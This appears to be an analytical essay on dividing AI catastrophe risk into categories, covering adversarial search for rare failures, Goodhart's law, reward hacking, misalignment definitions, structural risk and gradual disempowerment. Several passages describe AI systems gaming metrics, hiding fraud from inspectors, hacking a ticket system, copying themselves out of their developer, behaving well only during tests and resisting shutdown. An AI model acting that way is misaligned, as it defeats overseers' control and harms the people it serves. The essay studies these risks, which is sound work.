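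Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, measured how much a targeted search speeds up finding failures. They trained simulated humanoid robots to stand and counted any fall as a catastrophic failure. When they started the robots in random positions, a typical one fell about once in 110,000 attempts. When they used a program to predict which starting positions were risky, they found a fall after about 33 attempts. In a driving simulator, the same method cut the typical number of attempts needed to find a failure from about 1,000 to 5. The program had learned from the falls of earlier, clumsier versions of the same robot, so it would help much less if the finished robot failed in completely different ways.

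An opponent also changes what we can expect from several safeguards used together. If three independent safeguards each fail in 1% of cases, all three fail in

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = one case in a million.

"Independent" means that a case that gets past one safeguard is no more likely than any other to get past the rest. The calculation is correct for cases that arrive by chance. But if something picks out the one case in a million that defeats all three safeguards, they will fail every time.

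A fourth safeguard of the same quality would force an opponent who searches blindly to try a hundred times as many cases. Extra safeguards help less against an opponent who learns where to look. If such an opponent searched as efficiently as the program did with the humanoids, roughly 3,000 times better than chance, they would find a one-in-a-million failure in only a few hundred attempts.

The same fault can be reached with or without an adversary. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, a 2019 paper on image recognition, compares errors found by adding random noise to a picture with errors found by deliberate search. In one example, the program wrongly labelled both altered pictures "elephant", and both lay in the same connected region of errors. Dividing risks by whether there is an adversary therefore sorts the routes to a fault, as a division of causal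 routes should.

People can also run into rare faults by chance if they use a system often enough. If a system is used a billion times a day, a one-in-a-million fault would occur about 1,000 times a day. Whether that matters depends on how much damage the fault does each time. Uesato and colleagues imagine a car company for which one crash outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. The company would need at least 100 million miles of random test driving to be reasonably confident that its cars were safe enough, even if nobody was trying to make them crash.

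Shah and colleagues accept that mistakes could cause severe harm in two settings. An AI system doing research might invent a dangerous technology without recognising the danger, and armed forces might deploy AI in extreme situations for fear of falling behind their rivals. Their low estimate for mistakes therefore depends partly on people keeping AI systems out of such situations. That may be reasonable to expect of most companies, but it is a prediction about human behaviour, and the arithmetic doesn't support it.

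They also argue that defences against adversaries should be enough to prevent harm from mistakes. This is often true, since a safeguard that withstands a deliberate search for weaknesses should withstand most random errors of the same kind. But such a safeguard won't prevent every kind of error. For example, locking a hospital's drug cabinet against thieves doesn't stop a nurse with a key from taking out the wrong drug.

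### What "adversary" can mean

An adversary could be a person with bad intent, a system that knows it is going against its developer's wishes, or a mindless selection process that favours whatever gets past the safeguards.

The hacker attacking the water supply has bad intent, but Shah and colleagues describe a programming system with no obvious malice. Its training rewards it for the number of its changes that the company puts into use, so it learns to pursue that number instead of good code. The system knows the developers don't want the poor code that results, and it works against them without needing to wish them harm.

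Selection can work without a mind, as it does in bacteria. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infection contains a billion bacteria and that, for each of two drugs, one in ten million happens to be resistant. Doctors give the first drug, and about 100 bacteria survive. These multiply back to a billion, all resistant to the first drug. The doctors then switch to the second drug, and about 100 survive again. These survivors resist both drugs. No bacterium foresaw or planned this, which is why Carlsmith contrasted pathogens with power-seeking AI.

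Selection of this kind also affects measurements. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for errors in the scores.
- Extremal: pushing for very high scores leads to situations where the measure no longer tracks the goal.
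- Causal: intervening to raise the score changes the connection between the score and the goal.
- Adversarial: another agent, with different goals, exploits the measure.

The regressional version needs only an imperfect measure. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, and the two vary equally. A candidate who scores 4 points above average will then be only 2 points above average in quality, on average. Basketball illustrates the extremal version. Height usually helps a player, but *New paper* (2018), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Garrabrant worked, mentions a man whose pituitary disorder made him extremely tall and who needed leg braces to walk.

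Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of adversarial Goodhart requires another agent to act knowing how people will use the measure. Selection that defeats a safeguard doesn't meet that definition on its own, though the term sounds like a good fit. In their best-known example, British authorities in colonial India supposedly paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders wanted money and had no particular wish to harm the authorities, but they understood the scheme they were exploiting. Regressional and extremal Goodhart can happen without such knowledge.

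Reward hacking can happen with or without such knowledge. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) considers a reward that favours long answers because they tend to be more informative. Training on this reward could produce longer answers that are no better, without the model trying to fool anyone. The paper uses "adversarial Goodhart" only for cases where a model actively manipulates the measure. According to the paper, the models it studied were too weak to do that, and its results might not hold for more capable ones.

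Even without such manipulation, selection can do serious damage. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They prove that the outcome depends on how likely the measure is to differ from the goal by a very large amount. If such large errors are common enough, the highest scores may come mostly from the worst errors.

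### Which meaning supports the argument

The arithmetic about tests and safeguards depends on whether there is adversarial optimisation, meaning a search or selection process that favours whatever gets past the safeguards. Intent makes no difference to it. A vandal who types random requests into an AI system has bad intent, but three independent safeguards will still let through only one request in a million. The search program that Uesato and colleagues used had no intentions, and it found in 33 attempts what random testing found in 110,000.

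Knowledge adds a different problem because it allows foresight. In the infection example, if the doctors give both drugs at once, a bacterium must resist both to survive, and the chance that even one of the billion does so is about 1 in 100,000. Combining safeguards works well here because the bacteria can't prepare for the second drug or wait until the treatment is over. A planner might do both, and it could also behave well during tests, as Cohen and colleagues warned.

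Bad intent matters for deterrence, a remedy that the arithmetic leaves out. Shah and colleagues point out that societies prevent much deliberate harm by threatening people with prison. The threat can deter a hacker who is considering an attack, but not bacteria or a training process that happens to favour long answers.

The case for treating adversaries separately is sound, but the word "adversary" covers threats that need different precautions. Testing only random cases is not enough against any kind of selection. Developers need to worry about misleadingly good behaviour during tests mainly when a system can anticipate the tests, and threats of punishment work only on someone who understands them.

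### Harm that the AI "knows" about

Shah and colleagues say that a misaligned system causes harm "knowingly", but they use this word very broadly. They define an AI system's behaviour as misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that the designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training process. It is enough if researchers could train a probe to read the reason from the system's internal activity, even if the system can't put it into words.

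They contrast this with extrinsic reasons, which come from the surroundings. For example, an AI system might tell a joke about death that would normally be funny, without knowing that the user is at a funeral. That is a mistake, because nobody gave the system the information that made the joke hurtful.

The definition of misalignment covers instinctive biases. Shah and colleagues give the example of a system that rejects too many loan applications from a minority group because part of the model takes the applicant's group into account. The model may have no hostile aim and may not be trying to hide the bias. If it rejected 30% of qualified applicants from the minority and 15% of the others, ordinary testing on a few hundred randomly chosen applications would probably reveal the difference, even though the scheme puts the problem under the heading "the AI is an adversary". Shah and colleagues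 acknowledge that misalignment is easier to identify and address when the system has no long-term goal.

The broad definition also covers some honest errors. In another of their examples, developers train a system to trade shares, rewarding it for making money and penalising it when they catch it trading on inside information. The system may come to "honestly believe" that its trades are legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraudulent step. It has no hostile aim and, in the everyday sense, doesn't know that it is doing anything wrong. But the training has favoured fraud that gets past the inspectors, so ordinary testing may not be enough. A narrower definition based on conscious deception would miss this case.

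Mistakes can also involve selection. Shah and colleagues generally treat it as a mistake if an AI system designs a new compound without knowing about its destructive properties. Suppose a system screens ten million compounds and recommends the one with the lowest predicted toxicity. As in the regressional version of Goodhart's law, the recommended compound will tend to be one whose toxicity the predictions underestimate. There is no adversary here, but a chemist who checked the predictions on random compounds would think the recommended one safer than it is.

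In *Taking a responsible path to AGI*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, Dragan, Shah and colleagues (2025) define misalignment more narrowly, as an AI system pursuing a goal that differs from human intentions. Their example is a system that is asked to book cinema tickets and hacks into the ticketing system to get seats that are already taken. The biased loan model may not be pursuing any such goal, so it could be misaligned under the paper's definition but not the announcement's.

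Whether a harm counts as misalignment or a mistake can also depend on where we draw the boundary of the system. Suppose the power-grid agent could have looked up the faulty line in a maintenance database but didn't. The blackout was a mistake if we count only the model, which lacked the information, but it might count as misalignment if we include the database. Shah and colleagues say that, for specific inputs, examining the model is enough to assess misalignment, which puts the database outside the system. But as with the other divisions, someone has to make that choice before the blackout can be classified.

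### Overlaps and gaps

Shah and colleagues state that their four areas are "neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive". For instance, a misaligned AI system might recruit a criminal to help it copy itself out of the company that built it, which would be both misalignment and misuse. They recommend using the remedies for both. This is a sensible way to choose precautions, and the overlap becomes a problem only if someone adds up probabilities for the areas.

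Their definitions of misuse and misalignment also leave a gap when the developer wants to do harm, because both require harm that goes against the developer's intent. If a company deliberately built an AI system to seize power for its owners, and the system obeyed, neither definition would apply. The harm wouldn't be a mistake either, and it wouldn't be a structural risk if stopping the owners would have prevented it. This case is too important to leave out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, call misuse by an AI system's designers the most straightforward misuse scenario.

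Misuse, misalignment and mistakes differ in who the adversary is, if there is one, whereas structural risks differ from all three in how many parties are involved and how slowly the harm builds up. Shah and colleagues separate structural risks from mistakes partly by time. A mistake comes from a short sequence of outputs, while a structural harm develops slowly enough that, in principle, people have plenty of time to counteract it.

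We could divide every route to catastrophe by a single principle, which is whether anything is selecting for cases that get past the safeguards. This would make the developer who seizes power easier to place, since people who plan to defeat society's defences will look for weaknesses in them. But selection comes in degrees. Someone who tries ten cases is barely more likely than an ordinary user to find a rare fault, while someone who tries ten million is almost certain to find it. People can at least estimate the degree of selection from how many cases the process can try and how much it learns from each. We have no comparable way to estimate how strongly a system pursues a goal.

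### When one remedy makes another risk worse

Dividing risks by their remedies is most useful if treating one kind of risk leaves the others unchanged. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that reducing misalignment can increase the risk of misuse, because people need some control over an AI system to misuse it in a planned way, and alignment research provides that control. A system that reliably follows orders could be extremely useful to a dictator, who couldn't base a plan on one that ignores them.

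They consider a simple version of this argument, due to the philosopher Simon Friederich, in which a completely aligned AI system does whatever its operators want, so an operator with bad aims can use it for those aims. They don't think this proves that alignment must increase misuse, because the effect depends on whose goals the system serves and whether it keeps following people's wishes as those wishes change. If developers aligned it with the interests of everyone it could affect, nobody's interests would be left out. A system with fixed goals is harder to redirect, but it may end up misaligned when people want something else. They therefore describe a trade-off that depends on the circumstances rather than an unavoidable dilemma.

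In practice, they think many current techniques probably increase the risk of catastrophic misuse. One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model towards the answers people prefer. Companies use this to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Helpfulness and honesty make a model more useful to people with bad aims as well as good ones. Training for harmlessness works against this, but a designer with different aims could use the same technique to teach a model something else.

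The trade-off affects how we should judge a remedy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 6% through misalignment and 3% through misuse, with no overlap, for a total of 9%. If better alignment techniques reduce the misalignment figure to 2% but raise the misuse figure to 5%, the total falls to 7%.

| | Misalignment | Misuse | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 6% | 3% | 9% |
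| After | 2% | 5% | 7% |

Someone who looked only at misalignment would report an improvement of 4 percentage points, but the total risk has fallen by only 2. If misuse had risen to 8% instead, the total would have gone up to 10%. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't estimate the real size of the effect, and they admit their argument is speculative and covers only a few techniques.

Some remedies may avoid the trade-off. Research on robustness is meant to keep a system's behaviour stable in unfamiliar situations and under attack, so there is no obvious direct way it would make misuse easier. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also favour slowing the race between AI developers and requiring outside experts to assess systems before release, because each measure could reduce both misalignment and misuse.

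Reducing an AI system's agency probably doesn't avoid it. They suggest that lower agency reduces the risk of misalignment but raises the risk of misuse, because a system without goals of its own can't intentionally resist a bad instruction. They make this claim about systems more capable than people in nearly every way, and think that less capable agents may remain vulnerable to misuse. If they are right, Scientist AI's lack of goals raises its risk of misuse, and the second copy that guards its answers would protect people only while whoever controls the system left it on.

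## Dividing by social process instead of by the AI's nature

People sometimes switch off a safeguard that works. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone after the company's engineers had turned off its emergency brake. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

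*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses this crash to criticise the usual division of AI risk into accidents and misuse. Both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm, either a system behaving in an unintended way or a person using it badly. Better engineers might have helped Uber, but the pressure to cut corners would have remained. If most AI catastrophes would happen this way, sorting them by what the AI system is like puts the cause in the wrong place.

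Zwetsloot and Dafoe therefore add a structural perspective, which looks at how a technology changes the situation in which people make decisions, and how that situation affects the technology. Before the First World War, interlocking railway timetables forced European countries to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent but disputed account, this helped cause the war and made it larger, although the trains ran as intended and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect if it helped one country find another's hidden nuclear missiles. In a crisis, the second country might attack first for fear of losing its missiles, even if no AI system took part in the fighting.

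In situations like these, changing one person's or organisation's behaviour leaves the risk about the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten companies are racing to build AI and each has an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40%.

If one company became perfectly safe, the figure would fall only to 37%. A rule that halved the danger from each of the ten would lower it to 22%.

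Structural risk is harder to use as a category. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) warns that its boundaries would be vague and that it overlaps with accidents and misuse. For example, the engineers could have prevented the Uber crash by leaving the brake on, so that particular crash wasn't structural. But if we ask about crashes caused by cutting corners under pressure, changing one team might make little difference. Whether a harm counts as structural therefore depends on how broadly we describe it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe avoid this problem because they offer structure as a perspective to use alongside misuse and accidents, whereas the Google DeepMind scheme makes structural risk a separate area.

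### The dispute over accidents and misuse

Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, wants people to stop dividing existential risk into accidents and misuse. He thinks "accident" makes a catastrophe sound unpredictable, when he expects it to come from an obvious risk that people didn't take seriously enough. "Misuse" suggests that someone set out to destroy the world, which almost nobody wants to do. He argues that most people are somewhat selfish and will accept some risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Neither word fits a company that releases a system it knows to be dangerous because it expects to make money.

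Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, replied that accidents can be somebody's fault. If a driver shuts his eyes for 20 seconds on a dare and hits a shop, we still call it an accident. Shah made the same point about the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that nobody in particular had done wrong.

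Byrnes mainly wanted to keep the distinction between an AI system that does what its designers intended and one that does things they never wanted. He said newcomers need it because they often assume that anyone who warns about AI killing everybody must be imagining a villain. Krueger objected that the distinction assumes a single system with a single team behind it. Byrnes then gave an example that the distinction doesn't cover, in which two countries go to war, each side's AI does what its generals want, and everyone dies in the crossfire. Both AIs behaved as their designers wanted, but neither side necessarily misused its AI. He agreed that accident and misuse are not a good dichotomy for existential risk.

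Much of this dispute is about what the word "accident" implies. If we replace it with "unintended by the designers", Byrnes's distinction is still a good way to sort what AI systems do, but it doesn't cover every route to catastrophe. The discussion also produced a rule for some mixed cases. Rob Bensinger, who also writes about AI risk, would call it an accident if a would-be dictator lost control of his own AI, because the dictator's wishes made no difference to what happened.

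### The same outcome with different actors

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes* (2021), AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks it may not matter much who does what, and gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the others carry on and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still arrives. It can even be easier to talk the whole group out of going than to talk one person out of it.

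He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process. It is robust because it continues when someone interferes with one part, and agent-agnostic because different people or systems could carry out the same steps. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who gave Critch input on the idea, says roles such as producer and consumer explain the outcome of such a process better than the particular agents do.

Critch's main example is a story about what he calls the production web.

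1. Technology companies sell software that advises managers. Managers find that it can do nearly all of their jobs.
2. Companies that automate make decisions and deals faster. The others fall behind, so they automate too.
3. Automated companies in mining, construction, utilities and manufacturing trade more and more with each other, until together they need nothing from anyone else.
4. Regulators can't follow what the companies are doing. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so it is hard to prove in court that anyone has suffered.
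5. Even the companies' boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or only appeasing them. By the time everyone is sure, people depend on the companies for basic needs and can't stop them.
6. The companies use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

Critch then varies who does what in the story. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks keep up by automating themselves, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries relax their rules to attract business, and stricter countries have to do the same or lose influence. In a fast version, automated organisations that trade in a digital currency take over much of the economy within about a year. Every version ends the same way, because competition rewards whoever produces more quickly.

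One author wrote all of these stories, so their shared ending isn't independent evidence that competition would lead there. They do show that a catastrophe could have an explanation that we would miss by examining each AI system separately. Critch doesn't think this explanation replaces one about the systems themselves, any more than biology replaces chemistry. The two explanations suggest different remedies, which are for developers to give every system a strong preference against pushing people aside and for governments to reduce the pressure to compete. He thinks we arguably need both.

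He also describes a war in which two countries set their systems to retaliate automatically against any attack, and one system malfunctions. The malfunction is an accident, and better detectors would make it less likely. But it kills everyone only because each country has chosen to deter the other by threatening to retaliate. In his second version, people make the final decision, but everyone still dies because those people have orders to retaliate and the system gives them false information.

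### Sorting by responsibility

If the people around an AI system matter so much, we could sort catastrophes by who is responsible for them. *TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) does this with a tree of yes-or-no questions about the technology's creators. The method comes from safety engineers, who use similar trees to make sure they have covered every way a machine could fail.

| Question | If the answer is no | Example |
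| --- | --- | --- |
| Is one unified group primarily accountable? | Diffusion of responsibility | The production web |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | Bigger than expected | A company trains a filter on artificial hate speech, which leaks and spreads |
| Did they expect a substantial risk? | Worse than expected | An email assistant learns that making users anxious gets its suggestions accepted |
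| Did they intend harm? | Wilful indifference | A company keeps a profitable system although its staff warn that it may harm users |
| Were they mainly acting for a state? | Criminal weaponisation | Terrorists build an AI system for an attack |

If the answer to every question in the tree is yes, the harm counts as state weaponisation. The tree has no gaps or overlaps, as long as each question has a definite answer. Critch and Russell think the tree should be judged by whether it reveals new risks or helpful remedies.

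This division handles the first type of risk well, a type we easily forget when we look for a culprit. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. People later reversed the damage. Critch and Russell suggest that an institution should monitor how automated systems interact across the whole economy, since there may be no single company that notices the danger or is responsible for preventing it.

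The tree works less well for misuse, because its questions are about the creators' intentions and not the users'. If a terrorist designs a virus with an ordinary commercial model, answering them literally puts the disaster under one of the middle types, depending on what the company expected. A runaway agent has no category of its own. The same behaviour by the same agent would count as "worse than expected" if its developers thought it was safe, and as "wilful indifference" if they knew it might escape and released it anyway.

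*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which is about futures in which everyone dies, notes that Critch and Russell's tree also leaves out whether humans are involved in causing the catastrophe, and how many. This matters for prevention because a plan that needs thousands of willing people gives each of them a chance to refuse.

### Gradual catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) sorts catastrophes by how they unfold. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that weaken society until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse.

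She borrows from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect each other. A small disturbance spreads through connected systems, and each failure puts more strain on the rest. At some threshold, the whole system changes abruptly. Suppose, as an invented example, that a society can survive any shock smaller than 10, and that each year of disinformation, cyberattacks and job losses lowers this limit by 1. A financial crisis of size 4 would do no lasting damage at the start, but the same crisis six years later would be fatal. An investigator who looked only at the last event would blame the financial crisis.

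Kasirzadeh imagines such a collapse in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, and attackers use household devices to disrupt power grids. Small laboratories use AI to make deadlier germs. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and governments watch their citizens so closely that people censor themselves. Many of these problems already concern researchers who study AI's effects on society, and she argues that existential risk is less separate from their work than people often suppose.

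Her two types differ in several ways at once, including how suddenly the catastrophe happens, how many causes it has and how capable the AI is. A single superintelligent system that took over slowly and quietly, for example, would fit neither type well. The 2040 scenario also includes plenty of deliberate misuse, so "accumulative" describes how the harms combine but not what causes each one.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes another kind of gradual catastrophe, one that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that the economy, culture and the state serve human interests partly because people control them explicitly, through voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems depend on human participation.

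- Companies need workers, and they need customers who earn wages.
- Culture spreads through people, so ideas that ruin everyone who adopts them tend not to last.
- Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which makes it costly to ignore or mistreat them.

This protection weakens if AI can do the work in each area. In an invented example, a general strike might cost a government 60% of its revenue today, but only 5% once automated companies pay most of the taxes. Citizens could still strike, but the government would have much less reason to listen. The areas also affect each other. Companies that no longer need workers can spend their money on changing laws and public opinion, and those changes can make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be a permanent loss of human influence, and they note that Critch and Russell describe a gradual handover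 of control that matches their concern.

The *International AI Safety Report* of January 2025, by an international group of experts that Bengio chaired, makes a related distinction between active and passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for instance by resisting shutdown. In passive loss of control, people stop meaningfully overseeing the systems, perhaps because they trust them or can't keep up with them. The furniture company whose managers retired is a small example of the passive kind. Passive loss of control can lead to active loss, since a system that nobody oversees has more chances to resist if people later try to take back control.

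### Why people might not correct it

One objection to all these scenarios is that people would notice and intervene. A slow process gives people time, and on these accounts there may be no hostile machine working against them. Governments already regulate companies over dangers far smaller than human extinction, and nuclear powers have so far avoided destroying one another. A few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, so they could act without everyone's agreement.

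Critch and Russell reply that an industry can defend itself without being a single agent. People built the fossil fuel industry, and it is now very hard to shut down or even regulate, partly because oil companies interfere with regulation. Dependence makes an industry even harder to shut down. Some ants that feed on acacia trees lose the ability to digest anything else, and then have to protect the trees to survive. If automated companies supplied our food, even people who wanted to shut them down might face years of shortages if they did.

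This reply explains why correction could be difficult, but the outcome also depends on how strongly competition punishes companies that look after people. Suppose one company reinvests 99% of its income, while another reinvests 95% and spends more on human welfare. If their growth rates are proportional to how much they reinvest, then by the time the first has grown 10,000-fold, the second has grown

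10,000^(95/99) ≈ 6,900-fold.

Competition leaves the second company smaller but far from eliminated. If concern for people cut its reinvestment to 49.5%, half its rival's rate, it would have grown only 100-fold and be 1% of its rival's size. The production web is much more plausible if protecting people slows a company's growth a lot. It might, if the main burden is waiting for human approval while competitors act immediately.

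If each company's AI system served its owners faithfully, it should warn them that they were about to run out of drinking water, and it might even help them negotiate a way out. A system that satisfied its board while the board members' grandchildren lost their future would be misaligned in the ordinary sense. A defender of the story can reply that each board may have told its system to act faster and consult it less because other boards were doing the same. Each board would then get the speed it asked for, even though it wished everyone would slow down.

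I find this reply convincing for small losses of control but less so for extinction, because the warnings would become harder to ignore as the danger grew. But if the systems are not honest, or if people can't act together until they already depend on the companies, slow progress towards catastrophe offers much less protection. A shared risk gives everyone something to gain from an agreement, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe are right that hostile countries have sometimes cooperated, as the United States and the Soviet Union did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

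The gradual scenarios also need AI to keep improving while society deteriorates. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026), a critique of these scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as a shared assumption. This assumption seems harder to defend for Kasirzadeh's 2040, where attacks on power grids would make data centres hard to run, than for the production web, where the economy booms almost until the end.

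### Whether a market has goals

A process that continues when people try to stop it looks rather like something with a goal. If one country bans fully automated companies, they may move to another. One test, from the noughts-and-crosses example, is whether a system finds new routes to its outcome when someone blocks the usual one, and a market seems to pass. Dividing by social process would then still be dividing by goal-directedness, applied to a larger system.

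Critch says one could informally define an agent as a process that runs across several other agents and keeps functioning when someone interferes with one of them. He advises against this because he thinks calling such processes agents would cause more confusion than it is worth. He prefers to look for control loops, in which some pressure keeps bringing events back on course. Competition is one, because it removes slow producers whichever jobs they automate first.

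States are closer to agents than markets are. A government can adopt an objective, predict how its rivals will respond and hide its intentions. A market has no central body that does these things, but the companies in it do. When a market gets round a ban, some company has usually planned the move, and competition has rewarded it for succeeding. This process is adversarial optimisation, even if nobody intends the overall result. We can therefore explain why a market resists correction without deciding whether the market itself has goals.

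The remedies for AI systems and markets also differ. Developers can retrain an AI system or switch it off, but governments have to change a market's incentives through taxes, liability or treaties. Even someone who insists that markets have goals should probably treat the two separately when deciding what to do about them.

### Using two divisions at once

Social processes and the goals of AI systems can both help explain the same catastrophe. For each route to catastrophe, we can ask whether an AI system was pursuing a goal its developers hadn't intended, and separately whether one organisation could have prevented the catastrophe by acting differently. The percentages below are invented.

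| | One organisation could have prevented it | No single organisation could have |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An AI system pursues an unintended goal | A careless developer releases an agent that escapes: 4% | Many developers release agents they don't trust because their rivals are doing so: 5% |
| No AI system does | A group uses an obedient system to make a virus: 3% | Obedient systems run companies that compete until people lose all influence: 2% |

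The total risk is 14%. Unintended goals account for 9 percentage points (64% of the total) and structural causes for 7 (50%). Both shares are correct, and they add up to more than 100% because the 5 points in the top right cell count towards both. Perfect alignment research would remove the top row and leave a risk of 5%, while perfect coordination between developers and governments would remove the right-hand column and leave 7%. Doing both would still leave the 3% from the group with the virus.

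## Whether there is a fact about which systems have goals

The 9 points in the top row of that table depend on there being a fact about whether an AI system was pursuing a goal. If there is no such fact, two careful analysts could study the same escaped agent, agree about everything it did, and still put it in different rows. Dividing by agency or power-seeking would have the same problem, because both depend on what a system is trying to do.

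### The intentional stance

Most of this debate starts from Dennett, who described several ways to predict what something will do. With the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about its parts. With the design stance, we assume it will work as its designer intended, as when we expect an alarm clock to ring at seven without knowing what is inside it. With the intentional stance, we treat it as having beliefs and desires, as in Fernandez's definition of goal-directedness. On Dennett's account, a system has goals if the intentional stance predicts its behavior well.

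*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) illustrates this with a stone, a thermostat and one of AlphaGo's networks. If we say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, we still have to explain why it follows a curve, so physics is more useful. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if the room is too cold, turn on the heating" is about as simple as "keep the room at the right temperature". The mechanical description of the AlphaGo network is a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a great deal, even if the network only reacts to the current position without searching ahead.

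People disagree about how far the intentional stance makes goals depend on the observer. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, take it to mean, roughly, that there is no observer-independent truth about whether a system is a goal-directed agent. On that reading, goals are like constellations, which exist only because people grouped the stars.

Dennett himself thought that the patterns were real. For example, a file of a million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 has a very short description whether or not anybody notices it, while a file of a million coin tosses almost certainly doesn't have one. Similarly, whether we could predict a chess program's moves by treating it as wanting to win doesn't depend on whether we choose to treat it that way.

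### Comparing an agent with a device

If the patterns are real, we should be able to detect them without relying on anyone's impressions. Orseau and colleagues use a calculation instead of a human observer. In their experiments, a triangle moves around a small maze with four balloons, and the calculation compares two kinds of explanation for the triangle's path.

A "device" follows a table that gives its next move from its last move and whatever is in front of it, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". An "agent" heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with some chance of a mistake at each step. For each kind, the calculation finds how probable the triangle's actual moves would be, averaged over the possible tables or the possible goals and error rates. It starts from even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

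P(agent given the moves) = P(moves if agent) / [P(moves if agent) + P(moves if device)].

Orseau and colleagues report probabilities that imply these odds:

| What the triangle did | Better explanation | Approximate odds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to one |
| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | 940 to one |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon that was 36 steps away | Agent | 98,000 to one |
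| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | 12 to one |

An agent can therefore be clumsy and still count as an agent. But the result also depends on which explanations the researchers include. In another run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. If every possible agent keeps the same goal throughout, the device explanation wins by about a trillion to one, but for the same moves the agent explanation wins by about 700 trillion to one if agents can occasionally change goals.

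The calculation also depends on how much computing the observer can do. An observer with unlimited time could describe any agent as a device that runs a program for finding the best move, which would lengthen the description by only a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues suggest also counting the time a description takes to run, which makes the difference between agents and devices larger again. They call the resulting probability subjective, and it accounts for the observer's background knowledge and biases.

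### Changing what an action does

A stone that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe stops the water as well as something that wanted to stop it. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on actual behaviour could wrongly count this stone as an agent. They propose that agents are systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions affected the world differently. The stone fails this test because it would stay the same if someone widened the pipe. A company that sets prices to maximise profit passes, since it would change them if its customers became more sensitive to price.

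Their main example is a mouse on a row of three squares. It starts in the middle and chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it slips the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70%.

If it chooses left, the figure is 30%. An experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. If the mouse starts to choose left, its earlier choice depended on where the cheese was. This is much like Shah's test of reversing the rules of noughts and crosses.

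A further experiment shows what the mouse wants. The experimenter gives the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up, then changes how slippery the ice is. A mouse that cares only about cheese has no reason to respond to the change, because its position no longer affects how much cheese it gets, but a mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake will still adjust its choices.

This test is a big improvement for assessing AI risk, because the danger comes largely from what a system does when people change its situation. But the result depends on where we draw the system's boundary. If someone replaces a heater with a cooler, an ordinary thermostat will still turn the cooler on in a cold room, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and its designers together are an agent. Similarly,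 Kenton and colleagues say that for most systems trained by reinforcement learning, the training process is an agent but the finished system generally isn't, because it no longer adapts.

A language model is harder to place. Even after its training ends, it can read that a door is now locked and do something different. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested this by having the language model GPT-OSS-20B navigate small mazes. When a locked door blocked the way to the goal, the model collected the key in every run. When they removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs.

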